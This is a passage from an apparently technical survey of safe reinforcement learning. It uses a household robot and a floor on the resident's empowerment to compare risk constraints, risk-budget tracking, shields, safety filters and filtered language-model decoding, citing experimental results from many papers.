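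*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead measures the CVaR of a single period's cost in steady operation, which corresponds to the worst days in the hallway. It minimises this CVaR rather than constraining it. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) maximises reward subject to a CVaR limit, but the limit applies to the occupancy measure, so the hallway robot can again meet the floor early and then stop meeting it. With $\gamma=0.99$, the robot could block the hallway forever after 299 clear days.

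### Training with a risk constraint

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, extend Lagrangian training to chance and CVaR constraints. For a CVaR floor, the Lagrangian becomes

$$L=R(\pi)+\lambda\Big(\eta-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\eta-X,0)\big]-c\Big),$$

where $X$ is now the empowerment total or average for a run. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) uses a Lagrangian of this form to train four-legged robots with a floor on the worst returns.

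In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy many times and uses the results to adjust $\eta$, the policy and the multiplier $\lambda$. It raises $\eta$ if fewer than a fraction $\alpha$ of runs fall below it and lowers it if more do. It changes the policy to make runs with high reward more likely and runs below $\eta$ less likely, with a penalty of $\lambda/\alpha$ for each bit of shortfall. It updates $\lambda$ as before, but with the estimated CVaR in place of the average. The step sizes make $\eta$ adjust fastest and $\lambda$ slowest. Chow and colleagues prove that training converges, but only to a locally optimal policy.

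In experiments by Chow and colleagues, a simulated buyer had to decide when to purchase a good whose price could double or halve at each step. The constraint capped the average cost of the worst 5 per cent of runs, the tail average, at 3. An unconstrained policy had an overall average cost of 1.18 and a tail average of 4.46. Constrained policy gradients lowered the tail average to 2.00 but raised the overall average to 2.00. A related algorithm reached a tail average of 2.21 with an overall average of only 1.34. Both constrained tail averages were well below the limit, which Chow and colleagues attribute to local optima.

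They also tested a floor on the worst outcomes in an advertising simulator. The total number of clicks, with later clicks discounted, had to average at least 0.12 in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Training raised this average from 0.037 to 0.126, while the average over all cases fell from 0.396 to 0.287. They used 500,000 sample trajectories for the buyer and 1,000,000 for the advertisements.

### Keeping track of the risk budget

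If a constraint limits the total number of breaches, the best action can depend on how many have already happened. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, therefore add the remaining safety budget to the state. The budget starts at $d$, and each step with safety cost $\ell$ reduces it:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-\ell(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_\ell},\qquad z_0=d,$$

where $\gamma_\ell$ is the discount factor for safety costs. When the budget falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the usual task cost. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy without a multiplier.

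Suppose the hallway robot has a budget of 3 for each 30-day month, and each blocked day uses 1, without discounting. Clear days do not replenish the budget, so they cannot offset extra blocked days. The robot earns an average reward of 1.2 a day and never blocks the hallway on more than three days in a month. If it instead blocked the hallway at random on 10 per cent of days, it would earn the same average reward but block the hallway on more than three days in about 35 per cent of months.

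Sootla and colleagues prove that, with an infinite penalty, any optimal policy with a finite cost meets the constraint with probability one, but real training uses a finite penalty. In their pendulum experiment, all of their method's test runs stayed within the budget, while some runs of the Lagrangian methods and CPO exceeded it. A few of their method's runs also went over in a harder navigation task. In a double-pendulum task, removing the budget from the state made the policy too cautious, so it left part of its budget unused and performed worse. Their method does not prevent violations during training.

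A simpler way to enforce a joint constraint is to limit the sum of the step probabilities. By Boole's inequality,

$$\Pr(\text{any breach})\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(\text{breach at step }t).$$

The sum is the expected number of breaches, which a CMDP can limit directly. With a 10 per cent monthly limit, the hallway robot is allowed an average of at most 0.1 blocked days a month, so its average reward is about 1.007. The exact joint constraint allows 1.2, but only because every day can be blocked in one month out of ten. The limit on expected breaches prevents this, because it would mean an average of three blocked days a month.

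A joint limit is harder to set for an assistant that stays indefinitely, because any constant daily risk eventually makes a breach almost certain. The daily allowances must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay within the limit. For example, a 10 per cent limit could allow 5 per cent on the first day, 2.5 per cent on the second and half the previous day's allowance on each later day. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that recent constrained reinforcement learning methods either use Boole's inequality or assume that no violations happen after a known time.

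### Plans that stop being acceptable

A plan can meet a risk constraint at the start and fail it later, even if everything goes as planned. Suppose large deliveries arrive on 5 per cent of mornings, and the robot blocks the hallway only on those days. The evening before, the worst 10 per cent of outcomes average 2 bits, so the plan meets the CVaR floor. If a delivery then arrives, the plan is certain to leave the resident with 1 bit, which is below the floor.

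*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time consistent if, at every stage, the rest of the policy is still optimal given what has happened so far. If the robot reapplies the CVaR floor each morning, the delivery plan is not time consistent, because the best permitted action after a delivery is to keep the hallway clear.

One reply is to commit to the original plan. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) explains that this means changing $\alpha$ as events occur. After a delivery, $\alpha$ rises from 0.1 to 1, because every remaining outcome belongs to the original worst tenth. Without a delivery, it falls to about 0.053. This keeps later decisions consistent with the first, but the resident gets no new protection on the morning of a delivery.

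Nested risk measures evaluate each stage separately and then combine the results, starting from the end. With two stages, a nested CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[X\mid\text{what happened in the first stage}\big]\Big].$$

According to *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011), every time-consistent risk measure combines one-step measures in this way, so a planner can work backwards one step at a time.

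A nested CVaR can be extremely cautious. Suppose the robot blocks the hallway only if a delivery arrives and the garage is full. Each has an independent probability of 10 per cent, and the robot learns of the delivery first. The hallway is then blocked on 1 per cent of days, and the ordinary CVaR at 10 per cent is 2.8 bits. The nested CVaR is 1 bit, because it counts only the worst tenth of first-stage events, when a delivery arrives, and then only the worst tenth of outcomes that follow, when the garage is also full. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* gives a similar example in which an agent using a nested CVaR accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a very remote chance of losing 5.

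A nested measure also does not by itself keep a plan above the floor. The original delivery plan has a nested CVaR of 2 bits the evening before and 1 bit once the delivery arrives. The designer must impose the floor at every stage to keep the plan acceptable throughout, but then the robot can't block the hallway for deliveries at all.

A robot that replans without tracking the risk it has already taken can make the opposite mistake. Suppose each morning it plans to give up on the rest of the month with 10 per cent probability. Each plan meets a 10 per cent limit for the days that remain, but if the robot makes the same plan every morning, only 4 per cent of months are free of breaches. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* describes a similar difficulty with controllers that replan at every step, where each plan can satisfy the chance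 constraint while the actual probability of a violation remains hard to assess. Including the remaining risk budget in the state avoids this problem.

### Why rare breaches need many samples

Most runs give no information about the size or cause of a rare breach because they contain no breach. If the breach probability is 2 per cent, a batch of 100 runs contains about two breaches. Estimating that probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 4,900 independent runs. For a probability of 0.1 per cent, it takes about 100,000. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* shows that the relative variance of both the estimate and its policy gradient scales as $1/(pN)$ for a breach probability $p$ and $N$ runs. For CVaR, it scales as $1/(\alpha N)$, since CVaR depends only on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs.

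The paper's own method uses the mean and variance of all the runs instead. For a floor on empowerment with mean $m>c$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Cantelli's inequality gives

$$\Pr(X<c)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(m-c)^2}.$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most 10 per cent guarantees the chance constraint whatever the shape of the distribution, but it is stricter than the CVaR floor. In the hallway, it allows the robot to stack on only 2.6 per cent of days, for a reward of 1.05. Assuming a normal distribution would permit more stacking but can be badly wrong. In two of the paper's experiments, it would have underestimated the breach probability by factors of about 30,000 and 2 million.

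The experiments set a 2 per cent limit on the probability of a breach and trained each method 30 times. The table gives the percentage of runs whose average breach probability over the second half of training was within the limit, along with the average reward.

| Task | CVaR constraint: within limit | CVaR constraint: reward | Cantelli constraint: within limit | Cantelli constraint: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
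| Walking robot with limited battery | 0% | 123 | 100% | 81 |
| Navigation around hazards | 87% | 6.4 | 87% | 4.0 |
| Crossing a frozen lake | 53% | 0.93 | 87% | 0.67 |

In theory, a policy that meets a CVaR constraint also meets the chance constraint, but with estimated tails and approximate updates, the CVaR method failed in every training run of the walking robot. The Cantelli method was more reliable but earned less reward, and its updates don't guarantee that the next policy will meet the chance constraint.

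### Certifying a policy before deployment

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, give a stronger guarantee for small problems. Their constraint limits the probability that a run's discounted safety cost exceeds a budget. The algorithm samples what happens after each action in each state, then works backwards from the end to calculate the probability of exceeding the budget from every combination of state, remaining budget and time. At each step it uses the worst transition probabilities consistent with the samples, so with high probability it never underestimates the risk. If no policy passes, it returns "unresolved".

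The number of samples needed to certify safety grows as $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the margin by which a comparison policy stays below the permitted breach probability. Lu and Yi prove that no method can avoid this dependence in the worst case. Their guarantee assumes finitely many states, few possible outcomes of each action, and a planner that can solve the constrained problem.

In a test on a simulated power network with a battery, the algorithm had to keep the probability of excessive overload below 15 per cent. With 1,500 samples for each state and action, it produced a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best policy of the kind considered in all 60 trials, with a return of 4.464. The alternative was a limit on expected cost strict enough to imply the chance constraint. That approach produced no policy with up to 10,000 samples per state and action, and its average return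 was 4.455 with a million. The chance constraint therefore improved the return by only about 0.2 per cent, but the algorithm needed far less data.

For larger problems, Lu and Yi train a policy on sampled runs and then check it on new ones. For a single constraint, a margin of 1 percentage point and 95 per cent confidence, their formula requires about 74,000 new runs. If each run covers a month in the hallway, that many runs are practical only in a simulator, and the result applies to a real house only if the simulator is accurate.

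Checking the limit in the house itself takes much longer. If breaches are independent across days, 29 days without a breach show with 95 per cent confidence that the daily breach probability is below 10 per cent. A daily limit of 1 per cent requires 299 such days. If the limit is instead a 10 per cent chance of any breach in a month, the check requires 29 consecutive months without a breach.

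## Can a shield keep every step above the floor?

A shield checks each proposed action and replaces any that would break the floor now or make a later breach unavoidable. If the designer has a correct model of the house and tolerates no risk, a shield can keep the person at or above the floor at every step, even while the robot is still learning. Multipliers and risk constraints change the policy itself, so a robot that has learned badly can still break the floor. A shield works with any policy, but its guarantee weakens if the designer permits some risk or has to learn the model from data.

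*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two kinds of shield. A pre-shield gives the robot a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the robot choose first and substitutes another action if necessary. Their software, TempestPy, builds both from a model of the environment.

### Finding the safe set

Assume again that each state has a fixed number of bits, whatever the robot does later. Suppose the hallway robot now has a third action, ordering boxes too heavy for anyone to move. The hallway stays clear today, so the person has 3 bits, but the boxes arrive overnight and fill the hallway for good. The robot earns 1 today. On every later day, it earns 3 and the person has 1 bit.

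| State today | Person's empowerment | Possible states tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3 bits | Clear, blocked or ordered |
| Blocked | 1 bit | Clear, blocked or ordered |
| Ordered | 3 bits | Filled |
| Filled | 1 bit | Filled |

A shield that looks only one step ahead compares the person's empowerment today with the floor of 2 bits. It blocks stacking but allows the robot to order the boxes. A robot that maximises reward therefore orders them on the first day, and from the next morning every action leaves the person with 1 bit. With $\gamma=0.99$, the robot's normalised reward is 2.98 and the person's discounted empowerment is 1.02 bits.

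To catch the order, the shield needs the safe set, which contains the states from which some policy can keep the person above the floor for ever. The designer starts with every state that meets the floor,

$$\Omega_0=\{s:\ \mathcal{E}(s)\ge c\},$$

and then repeatedly removes states that have no action whose every possible result stays inside:

$$\Omega_{k+1}=\{s\in\Omega_k:\ \text{some action } a \text{ has } P(s'\mid s,a)=0 \text{ for every } s'\notin\Omega_k\}.$$

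The process ends when a pass removes no states. In the hallway, the starting set leaves out the blocked and filled states. The first pass removes the ordered state, because it always leads to the filled one. The clear state remains, because the robot can keep the hallway clear. The shield then permits only actions that are certain to keep the system in the safe set, so the robot keeps the hallway clear every day and earns 1.

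If the boxes took a month to arrive, the designer would need about thirty passes, and a shield with a shorter lookahead would allow the order. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues tested a similar delay in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their agent chose between two roads and had to follow its choice for 100 steps. One road was safe, while the other earned more but risked a slip into an unsafe state. Shields with lookaheads of up to 75 steps let the agent take the risky road, and its final policy was unsafe in 40.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 0.0 per cent for lookaheads of 100 steps or more.

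The possible results of an action also depend on other people. TempestPy can treat them as opponents who do whatever is worst for safety, so the guarantee holds however they behave. But this can leave the safe set empty, for example if the resident might at any moment fill the hallway with furniture that the robot cannot lift.

The model can omit features that do not affect safety, which keeps the calculation manageable. For a robot that must avoid a staircase, the model might need only position and speed. A floor on empowerment probably needs a much larger model, because almost anything in a house can affect what its resident can do.

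### Training behind a filter

Control engineers call a similar component a safety filter. A perfect filter always outputs an action that is certain to keep the system in the largest possible safe set, and it leaves a proposed action unchanged if that action already does so. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that a robot trained with a perfect filter can still earn as much reward as any safe policy. Their result addresses a common worry that overriding a robot's actions during training will make it learn a worse policy.

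The filtered behaviour is safe whatever the robot proposes, so the robot cannot earn more than the best safe policy would. The filter leaves the best safe policy unchanged, so the robot can still earn that policy's full reward. The filter acts as part of the learning algorithm's environment, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with bounded rewards also converges with the filter in place.

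Oh and colleagues assume that training starts inside the safe set, that the dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and that a perfect filter exists. An imperfect filter can reduce reward by blocking safe actions, or let the robot leave the safe set by permitting unsafe ones. Even when the theorem holds, the floor itself can reduce reward. In the hallway, a strict floor still allows only half the reward that a floor on the average allows.

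The filter has to stay in place after training. In the hallway, it turns every proposal into keeping the hallway clear, so all three proposals earn the same reward and training doesn't favor any of them. The robot could finish training with a policy that proposes stacking every day. This policy is optimal with the filter, but without it the person would have 1 bit of empowerment every day.

Oh and colleagues compared two filters on a simulated car, using two tasks and five training runs for each. The first filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and accepted the action only if the car could stop safely. It had no violations in training. The second filter used a learned estimate of whether the car was safe. It had some violations, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. The final rewards with both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered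 methods.

The stopping test works because a stationary car stays safe. An assistant could also stop acting, but this protects the person only if they keep their options while it is idle. Stopping is safe when the hallway is clear, but it doesn't help once the heavy boxes are on their way. It could even push the resident's empowerment below the floor if they need the robot to open the back door.

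### Why limited risk is harder to shield

A shield that rules out every risk can leave an assistant with very few permitted actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in a corridor with slippery cells and a pit. A classical zero-risk shield permitted only 2 per cent of the choices of an agent that ignored safety. Designers therefore often want to allow a small probability of a breach.

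A common method, the δ-shield, compares the risk after each action with the lowest risk achievable from the same state and blocks the action if the increase is too large. This limits the risk added at each step but not the total risk. In an example by Heck and colleagues, the agent faces an unavoidable 10 per cent risk at the last of three steps, and at each of the first two it can choose an action that adds another 10 per cent risk. Choosing one of these actions brings the total to 19 per cent, and choosing both brings it to 27.1 per cent. Under a 20 per cent limit, the agent could therefore take either action but not both. But each action raises the risk by the same factor, so a δ-shield that permits one also permits the other.

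Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit on the probability of a breach strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can both guarantee the limit and never interfere with a policy that already meets it. Their proof needs only five states. Suppose the robot receives one load of immovable boxes on a day that is equally likely to be wet or dry. In either weather, it can leave the boxes outside, which keeps the hallway clear for good, or fill the hallway with them for good. The probability of a breach must not exceed 50 per cent. A robot that fills the hallway only if the day is wet meets the limit, as does one that fills it only if the day is dry. A shield that never interferes with either robot must allow filling in both kinds of weather, so it also allows a robot to fill the hallway whatever the weather, which exceeds the limit.

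Now suppose the day is wet and the robot is about to fill the hallway. If the shield blocks this action, it interferes with the acceptable policy of filling the hallway only on a wet day. If the shield allows it, it has to block the same action on a dry day, because otherwise it would never block a robot that fills the hallway in any weather. But blocking it then interferes with the acceptable policy of filling the hallway only on a dry day.

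The limit depends partly on what the robot would have done in the other weather, and the shield has no information about that. This isn't a problem if the limit is zero, because filling the hallway is then wrong whatever the robot would have done in the other weather. It also isn't a problem if the designer can examine the whole policy in advance, as when certifying a frozen policy before deployment. But a shield has to work with policies that nobody has examined, including ones that are still changing.

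### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues propose three shields that each give up part of the ideal. The optimistic shield assumes that the robot would have made the safest choices in every situation that did not occur. It keeps a running total of the risk that the robot has added:

$$\sum_{k}\Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k)-V_{\min}(s_k)\big).$$

Here $V_{\min}(s_k)$ is the lowest achievable probability of a breach from state $s_k$, and $Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k)$ is the lowest achievable probability after the robot's choice $d_k$, which may be random. The weight $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of reaching that point. The shield permits a choice if the total does not exceed the limit minus the lowest achievable probability of a breach at the start.

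In the example, filling the hallway adds $0.5\times1=0.5$ on a wet day and the same on a dry day. Each amount is within the limit, so the optimistic shield permits both, and a robot that fills the hallway whatever the weather is certain to cause a breach. This shield never blocks an acceptable policy, but it guarantees only that the choices the robot actually makes are consistent with some acceptable policy.

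The pessimistic shield assumes that the robot would have made the riskiest choices in every situation that did not occur. It guarantees that the limit holds, but in the example it never lets the robot fill the hallway, because it assumes that the robot would have filled it in the other weather. In the experiments, it was about as restrictive as the classical shield.

A shield is saturated if it guarantees the limit and could not permit any further policy without breaking that guarantee. A problem usually has many saturated shields. One lets the robot fill the hallway only on a wet day, and another only on a dry day. Others let it fill the hallway with probability up to $p$ on a wet day and up to $1-p$ on a dry day. If the two branches were two customers instead of two kinds of weather, choosing a saturated shield would mean deciding which customer may lose their options.

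Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield in practice by starting with the classical shield and going through a log of the agent's past choices. They permit each choice if, with it included, the worst combination of permitted choices stays within the limit. The order of the log matters because a useless risky choice early in the log can use up the allowance for a useful one later.

The shield can also learn from choices made during use, as long as it updates only between episodes. If it updated during an episode, it could add permission to fill the hallway on a wet day when the day was wet, or on a dry day when the day was dry, so the robot would fill the hallway in either case.

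The table shows results for an agent that pursued reward without regard to safety. In the battery task, it had to serve as many requests as possible before its power ran out. The δ-shield limited the absolute increase in risk at each step.

| Shield | Corridor, 10% limit: breach probability | Corridor: choices permitted | Battery, 5% limit: breach probability | Battery: choices permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
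| None | 12.5% | All | 47.9% | All |
| Classical | 0% | 2% | 0% | 77% |
| δ-shield | 0% | 2% | 47.9% | About 100% |
| Built from a log | 10.0% | 20% | 5.0% | 85% |
| Built during use | 10.0% | 20% | 4.7% | 84% |

The δ-shield was as strict as the classical shield in one task and had no effect on safety in the other. Heck and colleagues' shields stayed within both limits and used almost all of the permitted risk. They require exact knowledge of the environment's probabilities, and building a permissive one can take tens of thousands of recorded choices.

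### Shields with learned models

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the conflict between safety and permissiveness by requiring the agent to declare, along with each action, how much of its remaining risk budget it assigns to each possible next state. The shield checks that the expected next budget does not exceed the current one.

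In the weather example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.5. Before it knows the weather, it can assign a budget of 1 to a wet day and 0 to a dry one, which averages 0.5. It may then fill the hallway if the day is wet. A robot that prefers dry days can do the opposite. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits meets the limit, and that some permitted policy earns about as much as any policy that meets it. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the shield now has the budget the robot committed to for the weather that does not occur.

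The same shield can handle uncertain probabilities. The designer computes a range for each probability from sampled transitions, and the shield uses the worst values in those ranges. If the chance of a wet day could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, the robot may fill the hallway on a wet day with a probability of at most 83 per cent, because $0.6\times0.83\approx0.5$. If the designer is 95 per cent confident that every true probability lies within its range, the shield's guarantee also holds with 95 per cent confidence.

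Enforcing a strict floor requires more than samples, because samples alone cannot show that a failure is impossible. If the back door opens in 1,000 out of 1,000 trials, the 95 per cent interval used by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues still allows a failure probability of about 0.37 per cent. They assume either that the designer knows which transitions can occur, or that every transition that can occur has at least a known minimum probability.

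The tests covered two variants each of three environments, including a version of Pacman. The robust shields met the required safety level, while a shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed it when samples were scarce. In one Pacman variant, the smallest samples gave probability ranges too wide to build any robust shield. Each safety rate came from only 15 evaluation episodes in each of three training runs, so the tests provide little evidence about rare failures.

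Robust shielding needs samples of every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, which the designer has to collect in a simulator or find in existing records. Brorholt and colleagues instead estimate the transition probabilities while the agent learns and rebuild the shield every 1,000 episodes. The designer has to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. A cautious shield can block an action only because nobody has tried it, which prevents the agent from collecting the data that would show the action is safe. The agent therefore ignores the shield on 5 per cent of steps and picks an action at random.

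This exploration removes any hard guarantee during training. If the hallway robot explored this way, it would have about a 1.7 per cent chance each day of ordering the heavy boxes. Half of households would lose their back door within 42 days, even with a perfect shield on all other days.

In the experiments, the method's value varied by environment. In an environment where a strong pull could drag the agent into a well, the shield cut the share of unsafe episodes under the final policy from 99.2 per cent to 3.9 per cent, but the reward fell from 30.4 to 8.3. In an aircraft task, the share was 7.3 per cent without a shield and 8.3 per cent with one, and the shield tended to keep the agent on the route it had explored most, even if a safer route existed.

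### Shields without a model

The designer of a robot that relies on cameras may have no usable list of states. Model-free shields replace the list with a critic, a learned function that predicts the future harm of each action. Their guarantees depend on the critic's accuracy.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the agent a budget for expected future costs. If the agent's proposed mix of actions would exceed the budget, the shield shifts just enough probability to the action that is safest by the critic's estimate to stay within it. Because the budget limits expected costs, ProSh permits policies that a classical shield would forbid, such as the hallway robot's coin toss. It therefore enforces the floor on average, not at every step.

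If the critic's error is never more than $\Delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within

$$\text{budget}+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Suppose the cost in the hallway is the number of bits missing each day. With $\gamma=0.99$, a permanently blocked hallway has a total discounted cost of 100. A critic error of 0.5, only 0.5% of that total, adds 100 to the bound, which is then loose enough to permit blocking the hallway for ever. The bound is therefore useful only if the critic is extremely accurate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the shield preserves the best reward only for deterministic environments.

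In tests, ProSh stayed within its cost limit throughout training on two simulated running robots, but it was less consistent on two tasks that involved reaching a goal among hazards. The budget method of Sootla and colleagues was safer on those two tasks but earned very little reward.

FAITH, which Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, developed for humanoid robots, aims at safety on every step. Its critic predicts the worst harm at any future time instead of adding up costs. For a floor on empowerment, the harm in state $s$ would be the shortfall $h(s)=c-\mathcal{E}(s)$, which is negative when the person has bits to spare. In a deterministic environment, the ideal critic satisfies

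$$Q(s,a)=\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The score of ordering the heavy boxes is 1, the later shortfall, so the ideal critic catches the order even though today's harm is $-1$.

A second network learns to change each proposed action as little as possible while keeping the critic's score at or below zero. If no action achieves this, the network moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. The task policy trains with this filter applied to its actions and receives only the task reward. The theorem of Oh and colleagues applies if the filter is perfect, but Zhang and colleagues state that their learned filter has no formal guarantee.

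One reason is that, in practice, training the critic involves discounting future harm. Under FAITH's discounted update, ordering boxes that arrive after $k$ days would have a score of $-1+2\gamma^k$ in the hallway. With $\gamma=0.99$, this is negative for $k\ge69$, so the filter would permit the order. The score would become positive as the delivery approached, but by then nobody could stop it.

FAITH's results are nevertheless good. A simulated humanoid with 29 joints had to walk without entering protected areas. It succeeded in 99.95 per cent of runs, compared with 80.4 per cent without a filter, and kept 97 per cent of the reward. In a task where a car drives in a circle, the average reward was 19.2 with training behind the filter and 9.0 without it. But the results also depended on the penalty for unsafe actions. In a simple braking task, reducing the maximum penalty to a quarter of its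 value lowered the share of safe runs from 100 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

A shield can also judge a whole behaviour, such as driving to the next junction, instead of a single step. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) give an agent a set of such behaviours, and a critic learns the probability that the agent will complete each one safely. The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing a behaviour by this safety probability, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. On a large map with pedestrians and a military zone, the shielded agent committed 87 per cent fewer violations than the same agent without a shield, even though the critic was still learning.

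However, reweighting does not rule out unsafe behaviour. If an agent is equally inclined towards a behaviour that is certainly safe and one that is only 10 per cent safe, it still chooses the dangerous one about 9 per cent of the time. The critic also predicts safety only until the behaviour ends, so if placing an order counted as a complete behaviour, the critic could rate the heavy boxes as safe.

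### Filtering a language model's next word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a filter can act before each one. Value-filtered decoding removes candidate tokens whose estimated value is below a threshold, and the model then chooses among the rest. For a floor on empowerment, the value could be a programmer's empowerment, in bits, after a coding assistant finishes and applies an edit.

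Let $V(x)$ be the expected final empowerment if the model continues the unfinished text $x$ in its usual way. This is an average over the next token $w$:

$$V(x)=\sum_w \pi(w\mid x)\,V(xw).$$

An average can't exceed its largest term, so if $V(x)$ is at least $c$, at least one next token also has a value of at least $c$. If the starting text meets the threshold, the filter therefore always leaves the model at least one token to write. Once the text is complete, its value is the person's actual empowerment, so every finished text meets the floor.

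The filter can be too strict if it values each token by how the model usually continues. Suppose a token leads to 1 bit of empowerment with a probability of 60 per cent and to 3 bits otherwise. Its value is 1.8 bits, so a filter with a 2-bit floor removes it, even though the filter could have steered the rest of the text towards 3 bits. A value based on the best possible continuation would keep the token, but it is harder to learn.

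The guarantee also depends on accurate value estimates. If they can be wrong by up to half a bit, a finished text can leave the person half a bit below the floor, and the filter can run out of permitted tokens partway through. In a conversation, the filter also can't control the person's replies, so an expected 2 bits could become 3 bits after one reply and 1 bit after another. To enforce a strict floor, the filter would need to use the value after the worst reply, as the safe set does.

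### The shield changes the person's options

According to Oh and colleagues, a designer can reuse one filter for any number of tasks as long as the dynamics and the set of forbidden states stay the same. A floor on empowerment may not meet this condition, because a person's options can depend on what the assistant will do next, and a shield changes the assistant's behavior.

In the version of the hallway where the resident decides in the evening, a robot that stacks every day puts every state below the floor, so the usual procedure returns an empty safe set. Under a shield that forbids stacking, every state would meet the floor, so the procedure would produce a shield that permits stacking. Remeasuring empowerment after each policy update led to the same cycle between forbidding and permitting stacking.

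The designer can break this cycle by judging each shield by the worst behaviour it permits. Suppose that each time the robot proposes stacking, the shield independently makes it keep the hallway clear instead with probability 61.3 per cent. The robot then stacks with probability at most 38.7 per cent, the limit that leaves the resident 2 bits of empowerment. So the shield restricts the robot to the behaviours that the worst-case bound on empowerment assumes.

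Finding such a shield is harder than finding an ordinary safe set because the designer has to search among shields. A stricter shield rules out more bad behaviours, so it can raise the worst-case empowerment of a state that was below the floor. The usual procedure never restores a state it has removed, so it can reject states that a stricter shield would make acceptable.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield for an ordinary risk limit permits a convex set of random choices at each point. In the example of the swapped buttons, however, the swapping probabilities that meet a floor on empowerment do not form a convex set. A shield that permitted both rare and near-constant swapping would let the assistant secretly mix the two and push empowerment below the floor. The shield therefore has to permit only one of them, and the person has to be told which.

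## What should the assistant do when the floor cannot be met?

Suppose the resident falls ill and can no longer get around the house reliably. The resident now has 1.5 bits of empowerment when the hallway is clear and 0.5 bits when it is blocked. The robot still earns a reward of 1 for a clear day and 3 for a day of stacking. The floor is still 2 bits, so no policy can meet it, and the designer has to choose what the robot should do instead.

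The right choice depends on why the floor cannot be met. The resident may already have a permanent illness when the robot arrives, so that no policy ever meets the floor. A healthy resident may have an accident after the robot has met the floor for months. Or the robot may be able to meet the floor only after a period below it, for example because a previous owner left the hallway full of boxes that take a week to move.

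A floor on the discounted average can miss an accident, because the average includes the good days before it. With $\gamma=0.99$, a resident who has 3 bits of empowerment for 41 days and 1.5 bits from then on still averages 2 bits. The designer has to apply the floor again from the current state to detect the accident.

### Signs that no policy meets the floor

In the linear programme, the floor now requires $1.5-x\ge2$, so the share of stacking $x$ would have to be at most $-0.5$. No occupancy measure can have a negative share, so the programme has no solution. The Slater margin is now $-0.5$ bits, which also shows that the floor cannot be met.

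A small positive margin is also a problem if the robot has to learn its environment from experience. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) prove a bound on the number of episodes needed to find a near-optimal policy with no violation. The bound grows with the inverse square of the margin, so shrinking the margin from 1 bit to 0.1 bits multiplies it by 100. If the designer accepts a small violation, the bound no longer depends on the margin.

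For larger programmes with known dynamics, Grontas and colleagues alternate between solving the decision problem and projecting the result onto the constraints. If no policy satisfies the constraints, the gap between the two results settles at the smallest shift of the constraints that would make them feasible. Because the gap can stall at a wrong value for a while, they instead declare the problem infeasible when successive occupancy measures have almost stopped changing but still violate a constraint.

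In Lagrangian training, a multiplier that keeps growing is a sign that the floor cannot be met. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, train a network that gives every state its own multiplier. The multiplier is zero where the policy meets the limit with room to spare, finite where the policy only just meets it, and grows without bound where no policy can. In their emergency braking example, a car that can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so at 30 metres from an obstacle no policy avoids the crash. Because training ends while the multiplier is still finite, they treat any multiplier above a chosen threshold as infinite. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) does the same in a motion planner for cars.

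The multiplier can be large even when the floor is feasible. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists two causes of infeasibility, a badly solved policy and a badly designed constraint, and the multiplier grows in response to both. It also grows early in training, when the robot has not yet learned to meet the floor. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replacing the single multiplier with a network makes the usual oscillations worse. But a single multiplier pools the risk over all states, so one ill resident among a hundred healthy ones would not make it grow.

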